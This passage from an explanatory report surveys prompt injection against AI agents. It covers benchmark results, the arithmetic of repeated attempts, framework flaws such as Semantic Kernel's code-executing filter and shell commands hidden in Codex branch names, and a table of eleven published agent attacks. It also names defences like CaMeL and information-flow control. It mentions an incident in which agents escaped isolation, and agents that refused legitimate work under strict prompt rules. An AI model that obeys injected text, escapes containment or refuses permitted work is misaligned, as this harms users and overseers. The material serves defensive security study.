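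The paper's criticism of fixed tests is harder to dispute. AgentDojo's fixed attack had a 0 percent success rate against GPT-5 Mini, with or without any of the defences, so testing with it alone would have missed the weaknesses that let the search succeed 47 to 81 percent of the time. *May I have your Attention?* had found the same pattern for StruQ and SecAlign three months earlier, using a different method.

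### OpenAI's recent results

Nasr and colleagues argued that training against a fixed set of attacks does not generalise to new ones. In earlier work on image classifiers, only training that kept generating new attacks produced meaningful resistance. OpenAI now does something similar with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it trained through self-play.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in the company's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23 percent of indirect attacks and GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 percent. Each attack was therefore about one-eighteenth as likely to succeed against the newer model. But OpenAI used GPT-Red as the attacker in both training and testing, so the result mostly shows resistance to an attacker the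 model was trained against.

A test with Gray Swan, which offers some outside evidence, used 1,810 attacks from the company's 2026 competitions. The attacks covered coding, other tool use and computer use, in which the agent operates a graphical screen. With safeguards on, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed was 8.5 percent for Astra and 27.0 percent for Sol. The competitions took place months before Astra's release, so the attackers could not adapt their attacks to it.

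TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that OpenAI's internal rates come from attempts in test environments and are not the probability of a real breach. It also reports lower indirect-injection rates for Sol's sister models, Terra (3.32 percent) and Luna (2.94 percent), than for Sol. The order was reversed in the Gray Swan benchmark results that Anthropic reported in July 2026, where Sol was more robust than the other GPT-5.6 models.

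### Anthropic's recent results

Those July figures come from the system card for Claude Opus 5. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes attack success rates of 0.2 percent on one attempt and 2.0 percent within 15. The rate within 15 attempts was 5.5 percent for the previous model, Opus 4.8, and 16.5 percent for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company.

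Opus 5's 2.0 percent and Astra's 8.5 percent are not directly comparable. Sol scored 20.0 percent within 15 attempts in Anthropic's report and 27.0 percent in OpenAI's, so the two tests must have differed in their attacks, settings or safeguards.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. In a section on agents without the extra safeguards used in production, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every injection test. However, it also reports that the model is in some cases more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions.

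Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists how the model treats pasted text in user messages among the behavioural differences from Opus 5. Pasted text is awkward for an instruction hierarchy because it arrives in the user's role even if someone else wrote it.

In Anthropic's browser tests, additional safeguards cut the per-attempt success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8, with extended reasoning on, from 31.5 percent to 0.5 percent, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against browser agents running the later Opus 5 across 129 test scenarios.

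The quality of the safeguards also matters. In an earlier test of its Chrome extension, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0 percent for Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6 percent with the original safeguards and 1.4 percent with improved ones. The attacker had 100 attempts per environment and combined techniques already known to work. This is a stronger test than a fixed list of attacks, but it may miss new attacks that a skilled person or Nasr and colleagues' search would find.

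### One model, different settings

A model that resists injection in one setting may fail in another. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment failed, even without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

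Anthropic's small model Haiku 5.5 has a similar weak spot in graphical computer use. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that, in tests run mostly without production safeguards, it largely matched the company's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark, it did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mainly in graphical computer use. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tests 13 models from six providers on two attack surfaces in AgentDojo. A company that wants to know how well its coding agent will resist injected instructions therefore needs results from coding tests, preferably with its own tools connected.

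### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A low success rate per attempt can still add up to a high risk. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each injection attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent, chance of succeeding at least once. Reducing the success rate to 0.1 percent lowers this to about 10 percent, but 1,000 attempts raise it back to about 63 percent.

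Real attempts are not independent, and published results differ from the formula's predictions. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100. Starting from 4.7 percent, the formula predicts about 38 percent with ten and 99 percent with 100. For Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface, it predicts near-certain success by the 200th attempt, but the measured rate was 78.6 percent.

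One likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an average success rate of 1 percent comes from one scenario in 100 where the attack always works and 99 where it never does. Even after 100 attempts at each scenario, the attack will have succeeded in only 1 percent of scenarios. More generally, if attempts within each scenario are independent, differences between scenarios can only lower the average chance of at least one success below the formula's prediction. Repeating the same failed text may also add little to the chance of success, because the model may reject it for the same reason each time.

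Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who sees why one text failed can write a better one. The fiftieth attempt may therefore have a much higher chance of success than the first. With AgentDojo's fixed attack, *p* was zero for undefended GPT-5 Mini, so the formula would predict no successes after any number of attempts, but the search attack succeeded in three-quarters of the scenarios.

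An attacker can also test injections on their own copy of an agent and send the victim only one that worked. The same text may then work against thousands of other users of the same agent. But failed attempts against a live system may alert its operator, who can block the sender or update a filter.

### Why resistance is still worth having

Training a model to resist injections makes attacks take more attempts. Nasr and colleagues' search needed a median of 14 queries to find its first successful injection on undefended Llama 3.3 70B, and 37 on MetaSecAlign, the same model with extra training. Both medians leave out scenarios where the search failed. A determined attacker can easily make 37 queries, but someone who sends one generic email to thousands of companies cannot tailor it to each company's agent. The fixed test is more relevant to that sort of attack, and on that test the extra training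 reduced the success rate from 35 to 5 percent. Nasr and colleagues likewise consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, as part of a broader defence.

A model can also make judgements that a fixed rule cannot express. A rule can allow or forbid the bug-sorting agent to install software packages, but a well-trained model can often tell whether a particular package has anything to do with the reported bug. It may also notice an attempt to get someone else's genuine bug closed as a duplicate, which the agent's permissions would allow. However, the model makes these judgements after reading the attacker's text, and good enough text can change them. Security researchers therefore do not want the model to be the only barrier.

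## Why does a secure model not make a secure agent?

A test of prompt-injection resistance measures how often a model does what the attacker wanted on a set of inputs. The risk of deploying that model also depends on the agent's permissions, the data it can reach, how the harness handles the model's output, and who can write text that the agent reads. All of these can differ between two products that use the same model.

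### One model, three deployments

Suppose a model follows one injected instruction in 1,000, and a company uses it in three places. A read-only assistant answers employees' questions from the staff handbook, which only HR can edit. A coding agent in a developer's terminal reads web pages and outside code and runs commands with the developer's permissions. An automated job reads every bug report from the public and has the credentials to publish new releases.

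| Deployment | Injection attempts in a year | Chance that at least one succeeds | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook assistant | 10 | 1% | A wrong answer to an employee |
| Developer's terminal | 100 | 10% | The developer's files and credentials |
| Release job | 1,000 | 63% | A backdoor in software that every customer installs |

The numbers of attempts are invented, and the calculation treats attempts as independent, though real ones are not. But the order would be the same under most assumptions, because anyone can file a bug report, while few people can edit the handbook. Even if the developer halved the model's failure rate, the release job would still have a 39 percent chance of being compromised. The company could do better by moving the release credentials to a separate job that never reads bug reports. An attacker could then cause only some vandalism, whatever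 the model's failure rate.

Researchers can estimate the real risk more accurately by testing whole agents. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) argue in *LivePI* that existing tests of indirect injection are often small, purely simulated or limited to a few channels. Their benchmark plants injections in email, downloaded files, web pages, repositories and group chats, in a setting that resembles real use. Even so, a result for an agent with one set of permissions is weak evidence of how much damage the same model could do with another.

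### Three kinds of failure

In the bug-report attack, the attacker gets the model to run a script. An agent can also fail because the harness handles the model's output unsafely, for example by executing a search term as code. An attacker can also exploit the harness directly, before the model produces any output.

A more resistant model is less likely to follow injected instructions. This gives some protection against unsafe handling of its output, because the attacker usually still needs the model to write the harmful text, though that text may be only an odd-looking search term. It doesn't protect against attacks that target the harness directly.

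### When the harness mishandles the model's output

Microsoft (2026) described two flaws its researchers found in Semantic Kernel, the company's open-source framework for building agents. A framework supplies ready-made parts of a harness, so a flaw in the framework can affect every agent built with it.

The researchers demonstrated CVE-2026-26030 on an agent that finds hotels. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called a search tool with "Paris" as the city. Semantic Kernel then pasted the city into a line of Python code and ran that line to filter the list of hotels, which is the same programming mistake that allows SQL injection. An attacker who could inject a prompt could make the model supply a "city" that ended the name early and continued as code.

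Semantic Kernel's developers had anticipated the danger. The framework rejected the line unless it had the form of a simple filter and contained no name on a list of dangerous functions. It also disabled Python's built-in functions before executing the line. The researchers got past these checks using names that the list omitted, and a single prompt then started a program on the machine running the agent. The flaw affected agents that used the Python package before version 1.39.4 and searched its in-memory store with default settings. The fixed version permits only a short list of safe operations, such as comparisons and arithmetic, and restricts which names and functions the filter can use.

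CVE-2026-25592, a vulnerability in Semantic Kernel, let an attacker get around a sandbox without exploiting a flaw in the sandbox itself. Semantic Kernel can run the model's Python code in an isolated container in Microsoft's cloud, and a helper function copies files from there to the host, the machine where the agent runs. In the .NET version, someone had accidentally marked this function as a tool, so the model could call it and choose where on the host to save a file. An injected prompt could make the agent write a program in the sandbox and copy it to the host's Windows startup folder, where it would run when the user signed in.

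Version 1.71.0 removed the function from the model's tools and added a destination check for developers who call it from their own code. The upload function accepted any file on the host and could copy credentials into the sandbox. Microsoft also added optional restrictions on uploads.

A more resistant model might have refused some of these injected prompts, and Microsoft gives no success rate for either attack. But the fixes do not depend on the model. If the framework never executes a city name as code, a malicious name from the model can do little harm. Microsoft tells developers that "your LLM is not a security boundary" and that they should treat any tool parameter the model can influence as attacker-controlled.

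Check Point, another security company, found similar problems across the industry. Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal presented eleven flaws at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August 2026. According to *Black Hat 2026* (2026), the flaws affected LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK). Morphic's *The Runtime Is the Bug* notes that most were types of bug that security teams have known about for decades.

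Callahan, in *Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework*, names three such classes. Insecure deserialisation rebuilds program objects from stored data in a way that can run an attacker's code. Server-side request forgery makes a server fetch an address the attacker chooses. Path traversal uses a file name that leads outside the intended folder. Developers can prevent these by restricting what the framework will rebuild, fetch or open. Callahan also reports that Google initially refused to classify its flaw as a bug.

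The title of the Check Point talk began "No Tools Required", and Morphic explains that an agent with no dangerous tools can still be compromised by reading the wrong thing. A developer who checks only the list of tools, as the lethal trifecta encourages, could miss such a flaw.

Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, attacked agents built with CrewAI and AutoGen but says neither framework is inherently vulnerable. It attributes the attacks' success to the model's limited resistance to injection and to badly configured or vulnerable tools. That explanation may be right for those attacks, but Check Point found flaws in both frameworks. Attacks that succeed without exploiting a framework do not show that the framework is safe.

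### When the attacker does not need the model

Check Point also disclosed a chain of flaws in LangGraph, which may be among the eleven. LangGraph saves an agent's state in checkpoints so it can resume work later. Express Computer's *Check Point finds vulnerability chain in LangGraph* explains that an attacker could use SQL injection to manipulate the database query that retrieves old checkpoints, then exploit insecure deserialisation to run code on the server. The attacker could steal credentials and past conversations without prompting the model.

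The chain affected only companies that ran LangGraph on their own servers, stored checkpoints in SQLite or Redis, and let users supply input to the vulnerable functions. LangGraph's developers patched all three flaws (CVE-2025-67644, CVE-2026-28277 and CVE-2026-27022).

A flaw in Codex involved an even simpler input, the name of a branch (a separate line of work in a repository). When a user gives the cloud version of Codex a task, OpenAI's software starts a container, copies the repository into it and logs in to GitHub with a short-lived token. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026) reports that BeyondTrust's Phantom Labs found a way to steal that token through the branch name.

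Enterprise Security Tech traces the flaw to poor checking of user input when Codex created a task. An attacker could put shell commands in the branch name, and the container would run them. OpenAI fixed this with stricter input checks, shell escaping (which makes the shell treat special characters as ordinary text) and token controls, according to TechRadar's *'Not just development tools'*. Training the model to reject suspicious branch names would not have helped, because the commands ran while the software was preparing the task.

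GitSpawn, a vulnerability that Manifold Security discovered, affects coding agents that run on a developer's own machine. Many of these agents start by running git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, to find out which project they are in and which files have changed. A repository's git configuration can contain commands that git will run. heise's *AI agents automatically execute git malicious code at startup* reports that these commands run with the developer's full privileges, outside the agent's sandbox and before the agent asks whether to trust the project.

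Cloning a repository with git creates a new configuration file instead of copying the original, so the attacker has to deliver the repository as a folder of files, for example in an archive. Hyrax, which sells a scanner for such files, warns that reviewing source code changes is not enough, because every source file may be harmless. Agent makers can remove the danger by disabling commands from the repository's configuration whenever the harness runs git. Waiting to run those commands until the user trusts the project would at least give the user a chance to refuse.

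A user who trusts a project may not realise what they are allowing it to do. Datadog Security Labs tested what a project can do after the user accepts it but before they type a prompt. In Codex, the project's MCP settings could start a program of the attacker's choice. In Claude Code, the project could change the list of folders where the system looks for programs, so the harness ran a file from the repository instead of the real git. Neither attack needed the model to respond or the user to approve a shell command.

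Another group of flaws, called CoreBreak, let attackers forge the model's tool calls. The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026) describes software from all three companies that could accept a tool call without checking that the model had generated it. In several attacks the model never ran, so its training and instructions were irrelevant.

On Amazon's AgentCore service, a logged-in user could add a tool call to the last message of a request, and the harness might execute it. Amazon fixed this flaw (CVE-2026-18830, severity score 8.6) by rejecting tool calls that come from the user. The attacks on Google's ADK required control over the session's recorded events or function calls written by the user, and the attacks on Vercel's software required hostile code already inside the sandbox. Google and Vercel both released fixed versions.

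A similar shortcut remained in Amazon's open-source Strands framework on 5 August 2026. It is dangerous only if an application lets untrusted people supply structured messages or change the stored conversation. Even then, the attacker can use only the tools the agent already has, so permissions still limit the damage when an attack bypasses the model.

### Treating the model as untrusted

In *From Prompts to Pwns*, presented at Black Hat, Lynch and Harang (2025) advised developers to assume that attackers can control an agent's model and to choose the agent's tools accordingly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues more generally that security should not depend on the model's behaviour and that the software around the model should enforce it.

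The researchers compare the model to a program on an ordinary computer. An operating system must safely handle any request from a hostile program. The trusted computing base (the operating system, sandbox, policy and reference monitor) should likewise withstand attacks by the model. An authorised user, administrator or developer sets the policy, and nothing the agent reads can give it more permissions. The model may still request a forbidden action, but if the reference monitor refuses, no security violation has occurred.

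The paper sets out five principles from computer security:

- Least privilege is the reason Android prevents apps from directly reading files that belong to other apps.
- Tamper resistance means that an attacker cannot alter the trusted computing base. For a coding agent, this includes the settings that determine which commands run without approval.
- Complete mediation was missing from Semantic Kernel's copying function, because files could leave the sandbox without a check on where they went.
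- Secure information flow, the aim of information-flow control, also rules out leaks by indirect routes such as name look-ups.
- The human weak link is a warning to allow for people's mistakes. Users approve prompts they do not understand, administrators write loose policies, and developers introduce bugs into the reference monitor.

These principles make security depend on the trusted computing base instead of the model, but the trusted computing base can also have flaws. GitSpawn, for example, bypasses the sandbox because the harness runs git outside it. The researchers therefore want the trusted computing base to be small and built for its purpose.

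The policy is also hard to write. An Android app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list its permissions in advance, while an agent's task may change with every message. People express rules such as "do not share sensitive data" in ordinary language, but a reference monitor checks file names, commands and network addresses. A second language model could translate the rules into those terms, but it could make mistakes, and an attacker could manipulate it too.

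### Eleven attacks

The paper applies its principles to eleven published attacks on agents and finds a failure of secure information flow in all of them. The table lists the other principles that the paper marks as violated, and a remedy for each attack. The remedies come from the paper, except those for SpAIware and Claude Code, which are the vendors' own fixes.

| Attack | What happened | Other principles violated | Remedy |
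|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A message made Copilot hide private data in a link for the user to click | Least privilege, complete mediation | Block hidden data in links and require approval to read sensitive data |
| Devin, exposed ports | A web page made the coding agent put its files on the public internet | Least privilege | Limit which ports the agent can open |
| SpAIware | A false memory leaked later ChatGPT conversations | Tamper resistance | Restrict image links |
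| Amp | The coding agent changed its own settings to run an attacker's commands | Tamper resistance | Stop the agent from editing its settings |
| DeepSeek | An uploaded file led to a script that stole the user's login token | Complete mediation | Keep uploaded text separate from web code |
| Terminal DiLLMa | A model's output contained control codes that the user's terminal obeyed | Complete mediation | Remove dangerous codes before display |
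| ChatGPT Operator | A GitHub issue led the browser agent to paste personal data into an attacker's page | Human weak link | Sandboxing or information-flow control, which remains an open problem |
| Devin, leaked secrets | Planted text made the agent send credentials to an attacker | Least privilege | Block unknown servers and deny access to secrets by default |
| Cursor AgentFlayer | A support ticket made the agent leak a developer's credentials | Least privilege | Limit the agent to the current project's folders |
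| Claude Code | Text in a code file made the agent leak keys through name look-ups | Least privilege | Require approval for ping |
| AI ClickFix | A web page made the agent paste a hidden command into a terminal | Least privilege, human weak link | Require consent before copying from browser to terminal |

The classification involves a good deal of judgement. The paper's written accounts add a failure of least privilege for SpAIware, and failures of complete mediation and tamper resistance for AgentFlayer. The paper does not classify AgentFlayer as a human failure, although the attack worked only if the developer had turned off approval prompts. Secure information flow failed in every attack, which is not surprising because most of the attacks stole data.

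The sample is also narrow, since ten of the eleven attacks come from Johann Rehberger's blog, Embrace the Red, which is one of the affiliations listed on the paper. It includes only successful attacks, so it cannot be used to estimate how often a well-designed system stops an attack.

The researchers identified a broken principle after each attack, but they did not test whether better controls would have prevented the attacks. That would have required rebuilding the eleven products with those controls and attacking them again. Such an experiment might have found new ways around the controls, or shown that they blocked too much useful work. The researchers only "postulate" that their proposed mechanisms would stop a large fraction of attacks.

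### Would a robust model be enough?

One objection is that a sufficiently robust model makes outside controls unnecessary. These controls take time to build, slow agents down and block some legitimate work, while the best models now resist most injections in published tests. A robust model may well be enough for the handbook assistant, because a successful attack on it achieves little.

The researchers accept that better models can greatly reduce successful attacks, but they give two reasons not to rely on models alone. First, natural-language instructions are ambiguous, so the model has to interpret what the user has authorised, and an attacker can influence that interpretation. Second, a model's behaviour can change from run to run, and even a model that always gives the same answer to the same input may take a forbidden action when an attacker changes the wording. Adding a second model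 as a guard does not solve this problem, because attackers can develop a separate trick for each model and combine them.

The argument from ambiguity is weaker than it first appears. Someone still has to turn the user's intentions into a policy, which the paper calls an open problem. But they can do this before the agent reads the attacker's text, and the text cannot then change the policy. The argument about changing behaviour is stronger where a single failure would do serious damage, as in the release job.

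Flaws such as GitSpawn and CoreBreak, which neither argument covers, are perhaps the clearest answer to the objection. Even a model that refused every injected instruction would not protect the developer from them.

The researchers would keep model training, but they favour systems in which the model plans and interprets meaning while separate software authorises its actions.

### Could a capable model defeat any containment?

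The opposite objection is that outside controls will fail as models improve, because a capable agent will find weaknesses in whatever confines it. The paper cites a September 2026 essay on this question by the cryptographer Matthew Green. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 seems to support the objection, because OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation without an outside attacker directing them.

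The researchers reply that the protections in that incident did not follow their principles, citing failures of complete mediation, secure information flow and least privilege. They conclude that the incident does not prove that containment is inherently ineffective. They admit that good containment is hard to build and test, especially when it depends on large, general-purpose services.

This reply is reasonable about one incident, but it could be made about any escape, because investigators can always find a missing check afterwards. Better evidence would come from a system designed according to the principles and then tested against highly capable agents. The objection has a similar weakness, because an escape from a poorly designed system does not show that a capable agent could escape from every system.

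The paper also replies that explicit policies are easier to evaluate and improve than a model's behaviour. An engineer can explain a refusal by pointing to the rule behind it, and can check the policy and its enforcement against a specification instead of only trying known attacks. They can also tighten a policy without accidentally permitting something it used to forbid. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee this, as the mixed results for Claude Opus 5.5 showed.

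All three advantages depend on software that enforces the policy correctly. Semantic Kernel explicitly banned dangerous code, but the researchers got past the ban because its list of forbidden names was incomplete. The developers could find and close the gap, knowing that the same trick would then fail with any model, but a capable agent may find the next gap before they do.

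## Which system designs limit the damage when the model is fooled?

Developers can limit the damage by restricting what an agent can do after it reads untrusted text. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) set the standard that it must be impossible for such text to trigger a harmful action. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to meet this standard with current language models, so each of their six designs limits the tasks an agent can do to make it more secure.

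### Fixed actions and fixed plans

In the simplest design, the action-selector pattern, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A shop's chatbot might only be able to send a customer the link to their last order or point them to the password settings. If the maintainers of the software project used this design, they could type "mark report 412 as a duplicate of report 380" and the model would turn the sentence into a command. Text planted in report 412 would have no effect, because the model would never read the report. But the maintainers wanted the model to find the duplicates itself, which it could not do without reading the reports.

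The plan-then-execute pattern is less strict. The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any results. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The assistant plans to read the calendar and then email the boss's address. A planted calendar entry cannot add a step or change the recipient, though it can change what the email says. If the bug-sorting agent planned to read the report, attach a label and post a reply, a planted report could not make it run a script. But the agent also could not reproduce the bug, because the right command depends on what the report says.

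An attacker can do damage even through a short plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to only two ordinary commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. A plan therefore has to restrict the arguments of each call as well as the choice of tools.

The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate copy of the model, which may return only a narrow answer. For example, when an agent collects this month's invoices, each copy reads one file and reports whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it cannot affect how the agent treats the other files. The pattern suits sorting and counting better than tasks that are harder to split up.

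Context minimisation defends against attacks in the user's own message. For example, a car dealer's chatbot can turn a customer's message into a database query, delete the message from the context, and write its reply from the query's results. The message cannot make the model offer a discount at that stage, but the model also cannot address anything in the message that the query left out.

### The Rule of Two

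Some developers need an agent that does more than these patterns allow. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a test for deciding when such an agent needs supervision. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
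- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, a person should approve the agent's actions, or the developer should find another reliable way to check them. Meta drew on Willison's lethal trifecta for this rule. Property C is broader than the trifecta's ability to send data out, so the rule also covers the attack in which an agent read a planted firewall log and redirected a company's domain.

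The bug-sorting agent has all three properties. The maintainers could remove A by accepting reports only from people they know, which would shut out most of the public. They could remove B by taking away the repository token and every secret, but then the agent could not attach labels itself. Or they could keep both and approve each command and reply themselves, which would take up the time the agent was supposed to save.

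One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent with properties B and C. Software filters everything the agent reads by author, so it can change production systems with little human involvement. People review sources that the filter wrongly blocks. Such an agent could not look up an error message on the open web. An agent can also change its configuration during a session. For example, it can do research on the web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

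Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't suit background processes well, because nobody is there to approve anything. It also says that a user may confirm a warning without reading it, and that an agent can satisfy the rule and still give a false answer.

### The dual-model pattern

In 2023, Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, stores the quarantined model's answers in named variables and gives the privileged model only the names.

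Suppose a maintainer wants to email the person who filed a report. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to find the address in the report, then calls the email tool with a variable name in place of the address. The orchestrator fills in the address just before the tool runs. An instruction hidden in the report can affect only the quarantined model, which cannot act on it.

The pattern protects the choice of actions but not their contents, because the quarantined model can still return whatever the attacker wants. If it drafts an email, the draft might contain hidden private data or a new injection aimed at the recipient's agent.

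Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reduce this risk for coding agents by restricting the form of the answers. In their safest design, the quarantined model converts outside documentation into a formal description of the available functions, with restrictions such as a 30-character limit on method names. The conversion is likely to remove an injection, but it also removes the explanations and example code, which programmers often need more than the list of functions.

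### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), adds a program and a security policy to the dual-model pattern. It works as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program that carries it out. It has not seen any untrusted text at this point.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. Where a step requires understanding a text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as a value.
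3. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their restrictions.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the policy and either makes the call or refuses it.

If the maintainers asked a CaMeL agent to deal with report 412, the privileged model might write this program:

```
report = read_report(412)
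kind   = quarantined("Crash, display fault or request?", report)
add_label(412, kind)
reply  = quarantined("Draft a short reply", report)
post_reply(412, reply)
steps  = quarantined("Which command reproduces the bug?", report)
run_command(steps)
```

Suppose the maintainers' policy lets a stranger's text determine a label or the wording of a public reply, but never a shell command. Public replies may contain only data that everyone is allowed to read. The interpreter would then make these decisions:

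| Value | Origin | Who may read it | Tool call | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 412 | Maintainer | Everyone | Read the report | Allowed |
| kind | Stranger's report | Everyone | Attach a label | Allowed |
| reply | Stranger's report | Everyone | Post a reply | Allowed |
| steps | Stranger's report | Everyone | Run a command | Refused |

Even if the report completely fools the quarantined model and "steps" contains the attacker's script, the interpreter blocks the call because the value came from a stranger, without having to check whether the command looks dangerous. If the program also used a private server log to draft the reply, only the maintainers would be allowed to read that reply, so the interpreter would not post it.

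The interpreter would also refuse an honest reporter's command, because it comes from a stranger too. To get honest reporters' bugs reproduced, the maintainers would have to approve each command or change the policy to allow such commands in a sandbox with no secrets or network connection.

CaMeL also has trouble with tasks where the next step depends on what the agent finds. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the plan cannot depend on results that arrive while the program runs. A coding agent, for example, usually runs a test, reads the error and then decides what to try.

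*CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents that work with services controlled by other teams. An attacker who controls one of these services can put instructions in its error messages. Developers cannot solve this by making the agents ignore outside errors, because the agents need them to fix bugs. Explicit rules in the prompt made the attacks much less successful, but also made the agents refuse a lot of legitimate work. Fu and colleagues suggest tying each message to its source's authority, so that a testing service could report a failed test but could not cause changes to a developer's files. They leave the design of such a system to future work.

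### What CaMeL costs

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of CaMeL, using GPT-5.2 and 96 user tasks from AgentDojo, the set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat environments. When nobody was attacking it, the agent completed 83 tasks (86.5 percent) without a defence and 35 (36.5 percent) with CaMeL in its strictest mode.

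Only 0.2 percent of the benchmark's existing injections succeeded against the undefended agent, which left CaMeL little room to improve. These injections were also fixed texts, which Nasr and colleagues showed are a weak test. Choi and colleagues added 108 attacks that used false data instead of instructions. Almost half of those succeeded against the undefended agent, but none succeeded against CaMeL's strict mode.

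Other versions of the system may not lose more than half the tasks. Choi and colleagues changed the format of AgentDojo's tool results and extended CaMeL's policies to cover the agent's final answers. A developer could also choose a less strict mode or a policy written for one product.

These designs also use more tokens than detectors and model training, according to Kolluri and colleagues. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 papers in *A Survey on Agentic Security* and also found that stronger protection consistently required more time and tokens. No type of defence did well on robustness, overhead, scalability and coverage at once.

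### Information-flow control

CaMeL's records of origins and readers are a form of information-flow control. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal account of how this works for agents. The account supports FIDES, a system the team built at Microsoft.

Each piece of data *x* has a label with two parts. Its integrity is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and its confidentiality is the set of people *R*(*x*) who may read it. When the agent derives *z* from *x* and *y*, the new label is the join of the two old ones:

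ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*)

The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. So *z* is trusted only if *x* and *y* are both trusted, and its permitted readers are *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*). If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of the two. A system can also label data with the set of people who could have written it. The join is then the union of the sets, because anyone who could change either document could have influenced the summary.

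Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a language model's context influenced an answer, so the software gives each answer the join of all the labels in that context.

The system checks labels when the agent tries to act. Costa and colleagues use two basic policies:

- **Trusted action:** the agent may make a consequential call only if the decision to make it and all its arguments are trusted.
- **Permitted flow:** the agent may send *x* to a set of recipients *S* only if *S* ⊆ *R*(*x*), meaning that every recipient is allowed to read it.

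The permitted-flow policy limits what a message can reveal, but it does not prevent prompt injection by itself, since an attacker could still make the agent send an unwanted message to someone allowed to read it. Kolluri and colleagues require a trusted action for most consequential calls, but they let an agent send data if the call satisfies either the trusted-action policy or the permitted-flow policy. A user can therefore deliberately send a private document to an outsider, but an injected instruction cannot make the agent do so.

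If the labels and policies are correct and the software enforces them, these rules hold whatever the model outputs. In FIDES, the guarantee covers only data that moves directly from one place to another, not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. For example, if the agent posts a reply only when a private file mentions a certain customer, the reply reveals that the customer is in the file, even if it contains nothing from the file. Costa and colleagues decided against blocking such indirect flows because doing so would rule out almost any public action after the agent reads something private. CaMeL's strict mode does track them, which probably accounts for some of the tasks it fails.

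### Controlled exceptions

Without exceptions, these rules would stop a company from ever publishing a figure from an internal report. Declassification permits the release of specific private information. Endorsement lets the agent treat certain untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose, such as following the installation steps in a library's documentation.

FIDES can make exceptions based on how much information an answer can carry. A yes or no carries one bit, a choice among eight bug labels carries three, and free text has no fixed limit. A policy might let a yes-or-no answer about a stranger's report decide whether the agent attaches the label "crash". An attacker who wrote the report could still cause the wrong answer, but could not fit a command into it.

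A policy exception that lets an agent reveal small amounts of private data also needs a limit on how often the agent can use it. If each public reply could reveal one bit of a private file, an attacker could collect a 160-bit key from 160 replies.

### How labels spread

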